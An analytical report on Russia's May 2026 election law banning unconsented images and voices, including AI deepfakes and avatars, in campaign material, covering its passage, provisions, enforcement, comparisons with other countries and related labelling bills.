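Dialog Regions does not count election deepfakes separately, but it told TASS that governors and other officials were the targets in 79% of cases. Vyacheslav Gladkov, governor of the Belgorod region on the Ukrainian border, appeared in 15 distinct deepfakes, more than anyone else. The governors of Astrakhan and Saratov followed with ten each. A forged video of a governor might be about an election, but it might also announce an evacuation or ask for money. Twenty regions held direct elections for governor in September 2025, and TASS's figures do not show how many deepfakes were about those elections.

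The timing only weakly supports the idea that elections drove the increase. Dialog Regions found three deepfakes in the third quarter of 2023, when Russians held regional elections, and four in the first quarter of 2024, when they voted for president. In 2025 it found 63 in August, 65 in September, the month of the vote, and an average of 96 a month from October to December. If campaigns had been the main cause, the numbers should have fallen after September.

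They did fall after the September 2024 elections, but Ukrainian forces had also entered the Kursk region that August. According to *Stop the Fakes!*, Tabak said that stories about the war accounted for 35% of views of false news in July and 81% in August. His figures cover all false news, so they cannot prove that the invasion caused the jump in deepfakes. However, one deepfake that Dialog Regions uses as an illustration shows a Kursk resident criticising the authorities on the state television channel Russia 24.

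Dialog Regions also kept changing the system it used to count deepfakes. It trained its models more than 70 times in two years, which overlaps with the period of fastest growth. It reported no fully generated deepfakes in 2024 and put them at 17% in 2025. Generators improved greatly between those years, but the system may also have missed some of the earlier ones. One of the organisation's tasks for 2026 is to get better at detecting fully synthetic content, which suggests that it may still be missing some.

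Reporting can also affect the share of officials among the targets. A governor's office has staff who will notice a forged speech by the governor and can pass it to Dialog Regions. A candidate for a town council or an opposition activist is less likely to have such staff. The 79% figure may therefore partly reflect who reports deepfakes to an organisation that works with the government.

Other figures also show an increase in deepfakes, but they differ on its size. In September 2025 a ministry spokesperson said that the first half of the year alone had produced three times as many as all of 2024, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Can fraudsters 'hack' Russians' accounts using deepfakes?* (2025). Dialog Regions' counts for the same period, 161 against 84, show slightly less than a doubling. The Bank of Russia reported that fraud involving deepfakes had risen 2.5-fold in a year, according to PLUS's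 *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal. How will Russia respond?* (2025). The bank's figure covers fraud rather than forged political video, but it makes it less likely that the whole increase came from changes in Dialog Regions' methods.

Organisations that develop detection systems also benefit when officials take deepfakes seriously. Dialog Regions probably presented its annual counts at an open meeting of an interagency working group on unlawful deepfakes in May 2026. In *VisionLabs' Practical Experience in Detecting Deepfakes*, Deshkina (2026) addressed that meeting on behalf of the company, which sells facial recognition and related products. Such an interest is a reason for outside researchers to check the counts, though it does not make them wrong.

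Even so, the numbers give the commission some reason to prepare for deepfakes before the Duma vote. They show that by late 2025 forgers were regularly making videos of regional governors, who are among United Russia's "locomotives". A forger who had faked a governor's announcement about an evacuation could use the same footage and software to fake one about polling stations. The numbers do not show that deepfakes had already misled enough voters to affect an election, and the commission published no estimate of its own.

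## How the law passed between February and May 2026

The bill that became the May 2026 law reached the State Duma on 19 February 2026, the same month the Central Election Commission said its proposals were ready. Bill No. 1155581-8 was titled "On Amendments to Certain Legislative Acts of the Russian Federation", which did not mention AI. Parliament and the president approved it in 72 days. Putin called the election about six weeks later, on 16 June.

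### The sponsors and their package

Thirteen deputies signed the bill, from United Russia, the LDPR, A Just Russia and New People. The Communists were the only one of the Duma's five party factions with no signatory. Kutafin Moscow State Law University's *Digest of Federal Laws and Bills* (2026) lists all the names. Two of the signatories had already addressed AI in elections. In 2024, Anton Gorelkin had suggested a complete ban on AI in campaigning. Sergey Kabyshev had written in the journal of the election commission's training centre, warning of forged statements by candidates.

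Four of the bill's thirteen sponsors were from the LDPR: Andrei Lugovoi, Vladimir Sysoev, Kaplan Panesh and Dmitry Novikov (not the Communist deputy of the same name). That proportion was well above the party's share of seats, even though the bill would stop the LDPR from campaigning with its AI version of Zhirinovsky.

The university's summary of the bill does not mention images or AI. It describes only a clause on regional and local elections, which let parties choose between publishing their programmes in a newspaper and putting them online. The bill was in fact a large package of changes to election law. Galimova (2026), in *La Russia tra processo elettorale, attività parlamentare e controllo digitale*, describes its other main parts:

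- electronic records of the results at territorial and district commissions as well as at polling stations;
- digital compilation of voter lists;
- a single, centralised set of procedures for observers;
- online publication of parties' and candidates' financial reports.

At first reading, deputies therefore voted on all of these provisions together. A deputy could have supported the bill because of the electronic records while disliking the rule on images, or the reverse, so how each party voted is weak evidence of what it thought about deepfakes.

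### What the April amendments added

The bill included a ban on AI images of dead people from the start. According to Galimova, the text of 19 February prohibited digitally created images of real, imaginary or deceased people in campaign material, apart from candidates' official photographs. The Russian business magazine Profile reported that the Duma's legislation committee had approved a ban on AI images of people, with an exception for candidates.

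Much of this repeated existing law as the Supreme Court had explained it in June 2024. The clearest addition was the explicit mention of imaginary people. The bill's position on them matched the appeal court's in the dispute over the Communists' Chelyabinsk leaflet.

By mid-April the committee had recommended a broader text for the second reading. www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* describes a ban on the voices and images of deceased and fictional people, "including those created using neural networks", so the ban also applied to ordinary photographs and old recordings. Galimova explains that for the LDPR this covered photographs and silhouettes of Zhirinovsky as well as synthetic audio and video. The Communists would no longer be able to use Lenin, Stalin or the symbolic and folklore characters that traditionally appear in their propaganda.

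The committee's text also added an exception for living people who were not candidates. A campaign could use such a person's face or voice if the person agreed in writing and had no restrictions on their electoral rights.

Voices and written consent were probably added to the bill at this stage. The original text, as Galimova describes it, mentions only images and makes an exception only for candidates. The article in the newspaper Vedomosti that she cites on Zhirinovsky's voice appeared on 13 April, almost two months after the bill was introduced. The timing is not certain, because she summarises the original text in a single sentence, which could leave out details, and uses "amendments" both for the bill itself and for later changes to it.

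A regional bill gives a good idea of the federal law's final wording. In June the parliament of the Irkutsk region, in Siberia, took up changes to its own election laws. Legislative Assembly of Irkutsk Oblast's *О проекте закона Иркутской области № ПЗ-1666* (2026) combines rules on images and voices with the same choice over party programmes, kind of electronic records and online financial reports as the federal package. The overlap is so close that the regional drafters almost certainly copied the federal law. Their text prohibits the image or voice of a person, "including a fictional or deceased one", and allows living non-candidates to appear with written consent. Both parts of the April text therefore seem to have survived into the law.

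### The votes and the signature

Every faction except the Communists supported the bill at first reading, www1.ru reports. Only votes in favour count towards the 226 needed, so it made no difference to the result whether the Communists voted against, abstained or did not vote. United Russia had 311 sitting deputies in the spring of 2026, by EPDE's count, and could have passed the bill alone. The support of the other three factions made it look like a cross-party measure.

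The Duma adopted the bill on 21 April. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026), it passed "in the second and final reading", which suggests that deputies held the second and third readings on the same day. If so, they had no time to reconsider the bill between settling its wording and approving it. The Federation Council approved the bill on 29 April, and Putin signed it on 2 May.

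None of these accounts gives the vote totals or the signed law's official number. They report how the factions voted at first reading, but not later. The Communists may have voted differently in April, and individual LDPR deputies may have changed their minds once the ban extended to photographs of their founder.

### Evidence of the commission's role

The timing suggests a connection with the Central Election Commission but does not prove one. The sponsors' names do not show whether the commission was involved, because it cannot introduce bills itself.

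The rest of the package is better evidence of the commission's involvement. The commission routinely handles electronic records, voter lists and procedures for observers, and deputies would have struggled to draft rules on them without its help. Galimova argues that these changes strengthened the commission's role as coordinator of the whole electoral process. The new image rule also gave the commission a task, since the Irkutsk version requires a campaign to prove a person's consent on a form that the CEC approves. It is plausible that the commission at least commented on the entire bill.

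The image rule applied only to campaign material, so the bill did little about the danger that Pamfilova had described in most detail, fake videos of violations at polling stations. The commission may have proposed something broader that deputies left out, or its proposals may not have matched its chair's warnings. The deputies may also have written the image rule themselves, since Gorelkin had wanted stricter limits on AI in campaigns long before the commission announced its proposals.

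Officials close to Putin were also thinking about AI in the campaign. Alexander Kharichev, who heads the presidential administration's department for monitoring and analysing social processes, said that AI would become an important part of election campaigns, according to www1.ru. His remark does not show that these officials were involved in the bill.

### The case for the law and the Communists' opposition

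Supporters presented the bill as protection against deception. Business Magazine lists the bill's aims as limiting the misuse of technology, including deepfakes, and making election campaigns more transparent. Galimova records a similar official justification, to prevent voter manipulation and stop the spread of content that could distort the public's view of candidates.

The consent rule fits these aims fairly well. Without it, a party could fake an endorsement by generating a video of a famous actor praising its candidate. Under the new rule, the party needs the actor's signature. The rule also addresses the government's privacy objection to the LDPR's 2023 bill.

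The ban on depicting the dead is harder to justify on the same grounds. Voters know that Lenin is dead, and his photograph on a Communist leaflet does not mislead them about who is standing. The argument for restricting a synthetic Zhirinovsky is better, because it could offer opinions on events after his death and appear to recommend candidates he never met. A label could solve most of that problem, but on 10 June the Duma rejected a separate bill on labelling AI video, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*.

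In the Irkutsk text, the requirement for written consent covers any image or voice, however the campaign made it. A party that photographed a nurse would need her written consent, just as it would if it generated a picture of her with AI. Deepfakes were part of the case for the law, but most of the material it regulated was ordinary photography and sound. Press coverage made the law look more closely tied to AI than it was. Business Magazine, for example, describes written consent as a requirement for images and voices created with AI.

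The authorities also cited foreign interference as a reason to control AI at elections. Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads the Federation Council's commission on state sovereignty, said hostile actors were looking for specialists in AI and the analysis of open sources, according to www1.ru. The image rule mainly constrains parties trying to stay on the ballot, since any such specialists would not submit their videos to a Russian election commission or ask anyone for written consent.

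The Communists' reasons for withholding support are less clear, because neither www1.ru nor EPDE quotes a Communist deputy on the vote. Two possible reasons are that the party had long defended AI in campaigning and that the bill would write its defeat over the Chelyabinsk leaflet into federal law. In August 2026 Communist deputies introduced a bill to make companies that provide access to large AI models label AI-made material, RIA Novosti (2026) reported. This suggests that the party preferred labelling to a ban, although it made the proposal six months after the image bill appeared.

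Some of the party's objections may have been unrelated to images. The package moved more of the count into a centralised computer system, and the Communists complained that spring that the authorities had kept their nominees off many territorial commissions. A party with fewer members on the commissions has good reason to worry about results that exist only in electronic form. This may have been a motive, but the party is not known to have given it.

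### Who gained from the ban

REM, the monitoring project, argues that the law favoured United Russia. Its June update, published by EPDE, says that the ban stopped the Communists from campaigning with images of Lenin and Stalin and the LDPR from using Zhirinovsky's, while United Russia could still use Putin's image if he consented. It also calls the measure "widely seen as a targeted restriction" on parties of the tolerated opposition. REM does not say who holds this view, but Galimova independently notes that several observers expected the rules to affect parties unequally.

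REM overstates what the law took from the Communists. They had formally lost the right to depict Lenin and Stalin by June 2024 at the latest, and invented workers in October 2025. The new law mattered to them because it removed any doubt about the ban and prompted officials to enforce a rule that those officials had apparently ignored. That summer, a regional election official objected to a photograph of a Lenin monument in a Communist newspaper, which Meduza describes as apparently the first enforcement of the ban.

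The LDPR probably lost more in legal terms, because the old restriction did not clearly apply to sound. A radio advertisement with Zhirinovsky's voice may have been lawful before, but the new law prohibited it.

The consent exception, which seems to have entered the bill only in April, gave United Russia a new ability to use Putin's image. Under the old rule, the party could not lawfully put him on its posters unless it had nominated him, even if he consented. REM therefore understates the change when it says that United Russia "retains" the ability to use his image.

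Every party could use the same exception, but its value to each depends on who is willing to sign. The Communists could put a popular actor on a leaflet, and New People could feature a well-known entrepreneur. They could also ask Putin, but he would be unlikely to let a competitor of United Russia use his image. Public figures may also find it safer to endorse the ruling party than an opposition one.

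The exception was particularly difficult for Yabloko to use because consent counts only if the person has no restrictions on their electoral rights. EPDE counts 32 Yabloko members whom the authorities had barred from the 2026 elections, including the party's chair, Nikolai Rybakov, whom a court had found guilty of displaying "extremist symbols". Yabloko could not have shown Rybakov under the old rule either, since he could not be a candidate. It still could not show him under the new rule, which let United Russia show its most popular supporter without nominating him.

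The main difficulty for REM's interpretation is that four LDPR deputies co-sponsored the bill and the party's faction supported it at first reading. They could hardly have missed its effect on the AI Zhirinovsky, because the original text already banned digital images of the dead. Only the ban's extension to his voice and ordinary photographs appears to have come later. The LDPR's 2023 bill had proposed almost the opposite.

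These accounts include no explanation from the four sponsors. They may have thought there was little left to defend after their own bill failed and the Supreme Court issued its guidance. They may have wanted other parts of the package. Or they may have signed because the Kremlin expected them to, which would fit Pertsev's description of the parliamentary opposition as largely loyal to Putin. LDPR still supported some restrictions afterwards. In July, its deputies proposed treating the use of deepfakes in a crime as an aggravating circumstance, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported.

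The last of these explanations would be consistent with REM's view, because a party can help to pass a law that harms it if refusing would harm it more. But the sponsorship makes it harder to argue that United Russia imposed the ban on an unwilling LDPR. The evidence supports a claim about the law's effects, which were to give United Russia access to the country's most prominent politician and to confirm that two of its competitors could not use their best-known figures.

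United Russia may not have been the only beneficiary. Galimova reports that polls showed the LDPR, the Communists and New People competing fairly closely for second place, far behind the ruling party. New People has no famous dead leader whose image it could lose, and two of its deputies, Anton Tkachev and Yaroslav Samylin, were among the sponsors.

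## What the May 2026 law allows and forbids

Under the May 2026 law, a campaign may not use a person's face or voice in its material unless one of three exceptions applies. This section uses the wording of the Irkutsk regional bill of June 2026, which almost certainly copies the federal law but may differ from it in small ways. The bill sets out the rule in nearly identical words for regional parliamentary elections and municipal elections.

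### The ban and its exceptions

The ban in the Irkutsk bill covers the image and voice of a human being, "including a fictional or deceased one". It extends to pictures and recordings made with "information technologies", a phrase broad enough to cover an AI model, a photo editor or a sound-mixing program. The bill's image rules don't define AI or deepfakes, and no definition is needed because the ban applies to both photographs and generated pictures.

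The older rule used the term "natural person", which in Russian law means a human being with rights and duties. The Chelyabinsk regional court could therefore clear the Communists' leaflet showing invented workers. The new ban uses *chelovek*, the everyday Russian word for a human being, and explicitly mentions fictional people, so a party can no longer win by arguing that the people it shows are invented.

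The bill adds the word *obraz* in brackets after the word for "image". *Obraz* can mean a likeness, a figure or a character, so it might cover depictions that voters can recognise without a portrait, such as a silhouette of Lenin or an actor made up to look like him. A cartoon bear should be allowed because it is not a human being, but a folk hero in human form probably is not.

The exceptions are:

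- **A party's own candidates.** A party may use the image and voice of anyone it has nominated, including people on its list.
- **The candidate.** Candidates may use their own image and voice.
- **Consenting adults.** A campaign may use the image and voice of another person who is a Russian citizen, is at least 18, has agreed in writing and is under none of the electoral restrictions that the bill lists.

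The exceptions for candidates also let them appear among an unspecified group of people, such as the crowd at a rally. Business Magazine describes this as permission to use a candidate's likeness in material for a broad audience, but the Irkutsk text refers to the people pictured with the candidate. The clause on consenting adults has no such allowance. A party that wants to show a consenting singer on stage may have to crop out the fans or get a signature from each recognisable one.

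For a party, "candidate" means its candidate in the election that the material is about, as the municipal version states explicitly. United Russia could put Sergey Lavrov, who was on its Duma list, on a Duma poster without any paperwork. It would need his written consent to use the same photograph on a leaflet for a town council election in which he was not standing.

The restrictions on who can consent come from Articles 3 and 4 of the Basic Guarantees law. Those in Article 4 apply to people serving prison sentences, people with a second citizenship or a foreign residence permit, people with certain serious convictions or recent penalties for displaying extremist symbols, and people with links to organisations that courts have banned as extremist. Most of these are also grounds for keeping someone off the ballot, so the rules on who can appear on a poster are close to the rules on who can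 stand for election. They have little to do with deception, since a genuine photograph of a supporter with a second citizenship would not mislead voters about the candidate.

Because the law covers voices, it applies to much more than deepfakes. The announcer in a party's radio advertisement is a living person whose voice the campaign reproduces, so on a plain reading the announcer must be an adult Russian citizen and sign a form. Using a text-to-speech program might not solve the problem, because officials could treat a synthetic narrator as the voice of a fictional person. A party could use a living singer's recording if the singer consented, but not one by Viktor Tsoi, the rock musician who died in 1990. Election commissions may read the clause less strictly, but the text does not guarantee that they will.

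### The consent form and the foreign-agent notice

A campaign that features a consenting adult in its material has to prove to the election commission that the person agreed and that none of the listed restrictions applies to them. It does this in a single document on the CEC's form, submitted with the papers that election law already requires before distribution. The Supreme Court's 2024 resolution lists those papers as a copy of the material, the addresses of whoever made and ordered it, and proof that the money came from the official campaign fund.

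Broadcast advertisements have a separate procedure. Under the old rules, a candidate or party that sent an advertisement to a television channel or newspaper also had to give the commission a copy and name the candidates shown in it. The Irkutsk bill requires them to name the candidates whose voices are used as well. If an advertisement sent to a broadcaster features a consenting adult, the candidate or party must submit the consent form with it.

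The text does not make clear whether a person must agree specifically to an AI version of themselves. It requires consent to the use of an image or voice, and that consent appears to cover both a studio portrait and a generated video. An actor who expected a portrait could therefore find that the party had generated a video. The CEC could prevent this by including a question about AI on its form, but the Irkutsk bill doesn't require one. The bill also doesn't specify how people can withdraw their consent, which matters if a celebrity falls out with a party during the campaign.

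The bill also requires campaign material to disclose when a person whose image or voice it uses is "affiliated with a foreign agent", for example as a recent employee of an organisation with that status. A foreign agent is a person or group that the Russian state considers to be under foreign influence, and the status bars people from standing for office. Foreign agents themselves probably cannot appear at all, because the Supreme Court's resolution bars them from taking part in campaigns unless they are candidates, and one of the listed restrictions seems to refer to them.

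Campaigns already had to give a similar notice for affiliated candidates. The resolution requires that notice to repeat the statute's exact phrase, without comment, and to take up a set amount of space. The Irkutsk bill sets no size for the new notice. Even a small notice would discourage campaigns, because a party that recruits a well-known doctor to improve its image gains little if the poster links the doctor to a foreign agent.

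### How the wording changed

The table compares the image rule as the Supreme Court summarised it in June 2024 with the rule in the Irkutsk bill.

| Matter | Before May 2026 | After May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign's own candidates | Images allowed | Images and voices allowed |
| Other living adults | Images forbidden, even with consent | Images and voices allowed with written consent, for Russian citizens under none of the listed restrictions |
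| Dead people | Images forbidden ("including a deceased one") | Images and voices forbidden |
| Invented people | Not mentioned; an appeal court treated them as forbidden | Images and voices forbidden ("including a fictional or deceased one") |
| Voices | Not mentioned | Same rule as for images |
| Digital material | Images made with "computer technologies" | Images and recordings made with "information technologies" |
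| Foreign-agent affiliation | Notice required for affiliated candidates | Notice required for any affiliated person shown or heard |

The law became looser on living people who are not candidates. This is probably the change most campaigns noticed, because they routinely use endorsements and pictures of ordinary supporters.

The law became stricter on sound, which the old image rule did not clearly cover, and on invented people, where an explicit prohibition replaced a disputed appeal ruling. It changed little for pictures of dead people.

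The Irkutsk bill does not change the older rule against passing off false images and sound as genuine. A deepfake in campaign material can therefore break two rules at once, and meeting the new conditions does not make a misleading video lawful.

### Who can punish a breach

The image clauses set no fines. They rely on Article 5.12 of the Code of Administrative Offences, the federal law on offences less serious than crimes, which already penalises people who make or distribute campaign material in breach of election law. The Irkutsk bill ties its new clauses to this article by adding them to existing lists of requirements, with the ban and the foreign-agent notice on one list and the consent form on another. If these lists work like their federal counterparts, a party commits an offence as soon as it orders a poster of Lenin, but a missing consent form becomes an offence only when the party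 starts distributing the material.

Under the Supreme Court's resolution, liability can extend to whoever orders the material, the designer who makes it and anyone who distributes it, including the owner of a website, social media page or messaging channel that is open to the public. The judge has to establish fault in each case. In the resolution's example, a postman who delivers unlawful leaflets on his employer's instructions has committed no offence, but the employer may have.

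Election commissions cannot impose fines, but an authorised voting member of a commission can open a case, as can prosecutors, the police and officials of Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. A justice of the peace usually decides the case, but a district judge does so if there has been a formal investigation, and military courts handle cases against soldiers. The court must rule within five days of receiving the file and cannot extend the deadline. The accused then has five days to appeal, and the higher court has another five to decide. Authorities have a year from the offence to obtain a penalty.

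A court needs a prosecutor's consent to fine a registered candidate or a voting member of an election commission, but not to fine a blogger or designer.

The Code sets separate fines for citizens, officials and organisations, with the lowest for citizens. In 2023 International IDEA put the maximum for a private individual at 2,500 roubles, about $30, for each instance. A fine that small would matter little to a party with a national campaign budget, which has more to fear from losing the material. Kommersant reported that the regional commission in Tyumen rejected 20,000 Communist newspapers in August 2026 over a photograph of a Lenin monument, and a print run that size is hard to replace a month before a vote.

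The image rule is also much easier to enforce than the rule on false material. Officials can see that a poster shows Lenin without asking an expert, but to show that somebody passed off a forged recording as genuine, they must first establish that it is forged. The resolution allows judges to use experts and technical tools for this, and allows screenshots as evidence if they show the page's address, the date and the time.

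### Six cases

Candidates may use **AI avatars** of themselves, and a party may use avatars of people it has nominated. These avatars need no consent form and, under the Irkutsk text, no label saying that AI made them. The rule on false images still applies, so a campaign could not generate a video of its candidate rescuing people from a flood and present it as news footage. The ban on minors also rules out showing the candidate as a child.

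The rules are harder to apply to an avatar that converses with voters, because campaigns must give the commission a copy of their material before they distribute it, and the model generates its answers during the conversation. A party could argue that a private reply to one voter is not meant for mass distribution and so is not campaign material. That argument would be weaker if the avatar gave thousands of people much the same answer.

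**A synthetic Zhirinovsky** is unlawful in campaign material. The LDPR's founder is dead, and the ban covers both his image and his voice. Labelling the material as synthetic would not make it lawful, because the ban applies whether or not voters know. His family could not consent for him, because consent must come from the person shown. If the party used an impersonator instead, he could consent to the use of his own face and voice, but he would still be presenting the likeness of a dead man, and officials could cite the word *obraz* to object.

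The LDPR can keep its Zhirinovsky neural network running between elections. It would have to be careful once a campaign begins, which for a party is the day it decides to nominate its candidates. Besides appeals for votes, the resolution's list of what counts as campaigning includes describing what might happen if a party wins, and activity that encourages a positive or negative attitude to a party. A synthetic Zhirinovsky that praised the LDPR's work in parliament throughout August could therefore count as campaigning, even if it never mentioned the election.

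The law also bans **images of fictional people**, so a party may not use a generated picture of a couple with two children on a poster about its child benefits policy. The ban applies even though such a picture puts nobody's privacy at risk and few voters would believe that the family had endorsed the party.

The party could hire real models for the parents if they were adult Russian citizens and signed the CEC's form. A stock photograph would rarely qualify, since many of the models are foreign and none of them signed the form. The party would have to remove the children, because the ban on minors applies even with consent. It might instead place one of its candidates among generated adults, relying on the clause about unspecified people. This reading is plausible but untested, as the clause may be meant for real crowds.

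The law doesn't specify how realistic a figure must be to count as a human being. Its ban clearly covers a photorealistic image of a mother, and prohibiting the stick figure on a road sign would be absurd. The new wording leaves commissions to decide the cases in between, such as cartoons, mosaics and the Soviet-style art that the Chelyabinsk Communists used.

**A consenting celebrity** may appear in a photograph or as an AI likeness. The party files the form with the advertisement, and the celebrity must not be under any of the listed restrictions, which would rule out, for example, an actor with an Israeli passport.

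Consent to use a person's image does not cover their statements, which the older rule still governs. If United Russia generated a video of a consenting actor calling for votes, it would need permission for the actor's image, voice and words. The same rule limits how the party can use Putin. His consent allows his portrait on a poster, but the resolution prohibits campaigns from using statements that officials make while performing official duties, so a clip from a presidential speech could be off limits.

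**A fake video of a rival in a party advertisement** requires the rival's written consent, because the rival is another party's candidate. The rival would almost certainly refuse. If the party presents the video as real, it also breaks the rule on false material. If the video shows the rival saying invented words, it may break the rule on statements too.

Parties may not use their television airtime to call for votes against a rival or to turn voters against one, even if what they say is true. Article 5.8 of the Code covers breaches.

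The image rule also applies to genuine video of a rival. If a candidate took a bribe on camera, an opponent could not use the footage in an online advertisement without that candidate's permission, though journalists could still report it. The old rule had the same effect, and parliament did not add an exception for genuine footage of public figures.

**An anonymous fake spread online** may be campaign material, depending on whom it shows. Under the resolution, material about a person can be campaigning for or against them only if they are a candidate. A forged video of a governor announcing an evacuation is therefore not campaign material if the governor is not standing. It could be if the governor is on United Russia's list, as many were in 2026, and the video makes voters think worse of him, even without an explicit appeal to vote against him.

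Consider a forged clip of a Duma candidate admitting to theft, posted on a public channel in early September. It is campaign material, and it breaks the law in more ways than its author is likely to know:

- The candidate has not consented to the use of their image or voice.
- The clip is false and the author has passed it off as genuine.
- It does not identify who made it, as audiovisual campaign material must.
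- Nobody gave the commission a copy first.
- If the author paid for an AI service or for promotion, the money came from outside an official campaign fund.

If the clip appears after midnight on the first day of voting, it also breaks the ban on campaigning outside the permitted period, and Article 5.10 sets a separate penalty for that.

The clip's author and anyone who ordered it are liable. The channel's owner can be liable for distributing it even if someone else made it. People who forward it to a public audience could also face a case, but a judge would have to find them at fault, which should be harder if they reasonably believed the clip was real. The authorities can't enforce any of this unless they identify someone, and they may not do so before the election is over. RIA Novosti reported that Putin signed a law in July 2026 that lets users label AI-made audio and video, but forgers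 have no reason to do so.

The fake that worried Pamfilova most, a precinct official stuffing a ballot box, usually falls outside the image rule because it neither supports nor attacks a candidate or party. It may still be unlawful under Article 5.5 of the Code, which covers breaches of the rules on publishing election information. Under the resolution, election information must be objective and accurate, including online, and anyone who breaks the rules for publishing it on the internet can be liable. Prosecutors could plausibly argue that a forged clip of vote-rigging is inaccurate information about the conduct of the election, which would let the authorities penalize such clips without relying on the May 2026 law.

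The drawback is that a court would first have to decide whether the recording is false. An observer who posts a real video of ballot-stuffing could face the same charge if the commission insists the video is fake. The resolution's provision for outside experts helps only if judges use it and the experts are independent.

### Laws that depend on deception

Most American states that regulate election deepfakes take a different approach. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with laws on AI-generated political advertising as of June 2026, and notes that federal law does not yet regulate it. Some states ban certain deepfakes and others require a disclaimer. A 2019 Texas law, one of the earliest, made it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to hurt a candidate or sway an election and publish it within 30 days of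 the vote. It defined a deepfake as a video, made with intent to deceive, that shows a real person doing something they never did.

Under the Texas definition, the invented family is lawful because no member of it is a real person. A clearly labelled deepfake of Zhirinovsky would be hard to prosecute because the label makes intent to deceive difficult to show. The forged confession is criminal whether a party or an anonymous blogger publishes it, while genuine footage of a rival taking a bribe is lawful. The Russian image rule prohibits all of these in campaign material, including the genuine footage.

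Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* describes a more administrative model in Maryland, where a law in effect since 1 June 2026 requires the state's elections administrator to act on credible reports of election misinformation. This addresses the ballot-stuffing problem more closely than Russia's image rule does, because a false report about voting can do damage without mentioning a candidate. In Australia, New South Wales also passed an act in 2026 that makes deception the deciding factor.

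Russia lets candidates use AI on themselves, which other countries restrict. A Russian candidate can use it to look younger and speak more fluently, as long as the campaign does not pass off something false as genuine. According to Ilyinykh, Indonesia's Constitutional Court in 2025 prohibited candidates from using neural networks because this distorted people's real appearance. If the aim is to stop voters forming a distorted idea of a candidate, as the Russian Constitutional Court has put it, the Indonesian restriction serves that aim more directly than a ban on invented people.

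The Russian approach does have the advantage of speed. A commission can check a poster against a list of candidates and consent forms in minutes, before anyone distributes it, and a party knows in advance that a picture of Lenin will be rejected. Laws against deception require officials to prove that something is false, and often what its maker intended, which can take longer than the campaign.

But the quick check works only on campaigns that submit their material, and those are the least likely to forge a rival's confession, because their names and payment details are on file. Russian officials dealing with an anonymous clip face much the same difficulties as American ones. They have to find out who made it and, if they want to punish the falsehood itself, prove that the clip is false. Once they have found whoever made a fake about a candidate, the May 2026 law gives them a charge that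 is easier to prove, because they need only show that the candidate did not consent.

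## Labelling and criminal penalties: the other bills of 2026

The May 2026 law restricts the use of faces and voices only in campaign material, so it usually doesn't cover a forged video of an official stuffing a ballot box. Deputies and ministries were also working on measures that could apply to anyone who made or spread a deepfake. Some would have required labels on AI-made content, and others would have increased the punishment for crimes committed with it. When voting began on 18 September, no labelling requirement was in force and the criminal proposals were still drafts.

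### The bill to label AI video

The deputies Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin submitted Bill No. 1069302-8 to the Duma in November 2025. It would have made the owners of social networks, video-hosting sites and other online platforms label "synthetic video material". According to KKMP, a law firm that analysed the text, this meant any video wholly or partly created, changed or processed with AI so that it imitated real objects, people, events or actions. A fake clip of ballot stuffing would have met that definition even if it mentioned no party or candidate.

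Each video needed two labels. The first was a visible notice, such as "Generated by AI", that stayed on screen throughout playback. The second was a machine-readable tag in the file's metadata that recorded the use of AI, the date of the tag and the platform's owner. The tag had to survive copying and downloading so that another site could recognise the video if somebody uploaded it again. That would have been hard to guarantee, since many services strip metadata when they compress a video.

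A companion bill proposed fining citizens 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for missing labels, officials 100,000 to 200,000 and organisations 200,000 to 500,000. The top fine for a citizen was 20 times what a private individual risked in 2023 for unlawful campaign material. The Duma returned the bill on 28 November because it lacked the required government opinion.

The labelling bill did not cover sound recordings, so a cloned voice in a supposed phone call would have needed no label. Sostav (2026), a Russian advertising trade site, relays a Kommersant report that the bill covered images and text as well as video. According to KKMP's analysis and Digital Policy Alert's summary, which follow the bill's wording more closely, it covered only video.

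### The argument over enforcement

In April 2026, the Duma's information policy committee advised deputies to reject the bill, calling it excessive and hard to carry out. Its deputy chair, Anton Gorelkin, argued that "we would have to label 90% of the entire internet" while scammers would label nothing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the committee's chair, Sergei Boyarsky, had argued for "some mandatory labeling" in www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025), saying people have a right to know whether a human or an AI wrote what they read.

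Gorelkin's 90% looks like a figure of speech, because the bill covered only video that imitated reality, but there was a real problem behind it. KKMP could not tell whether the definition included video merely cleaned up with simple AI tools, for example to remove noise or correct the colours. If it did, platforms would have had to label a lot of genuine footage, and viewers would soon have stopped noticing the labels.

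His point about scammers is stronger, but it applies to almost any rule against deception, including the complete ban on AI in campaigning that he had suggested in 2024. Gusev had a good answer to it when he presented the bill in June. He told deputies that anyone who posts an AI-made video without saying so is responsible for that. The missing label would itself be the offence, so the authorities would not have to prove that whoever posted the video meant to deceive anyone or that it did any harm. Gusev also said that 70% of Russians could not tell AI-generated video from real footage, and that a label would make checking easy at no extra cost.

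The bill's text supported another reply to Gorelkin. KKMP read the bill as requiring platforms, but not the people who make videos, to label them. A forger's refusal to cooperate would then matter less, because the platform would have to find and label the forgery.

That would have required detection software good enough to check everything users uploaded. KKMP expected platforms to need automatic screening, new ways of processing uploads and a review of videos they had already published, which contradicts Gusev's claim about costs. During an election, a forged clip that escaped detection might seem more trustworthy because it had no label, and officials could use a wrong label to dismiss a genuine recording of ballot stuffing.

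Gusev's speech and KKMP's reading also differ on who would have been liable. The two are compatible if the owner of a social media page counts as the owner of an information resource, and the proposed fines for citizens suggest that the sponsors may have meant this. Gorelkin complained that the sponsors had not settled at what stage somebody should add the label or who would be responsible for its accuracy. The criticism was fair, but deputies could have fixed the draft with amendments if they had supported the idea. The Duma rejected the bill on 10 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

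### Optional labels in the July AI law

The government was also preparing a much wider law on AI at the time. The digital development ministry's mid-March draft included a rule on labelling audio and video. By 22 June the draft no longer included the duty to label, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Large companies and business associations had criticised the first version, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), which does not specify whether labelling was among their complaints.

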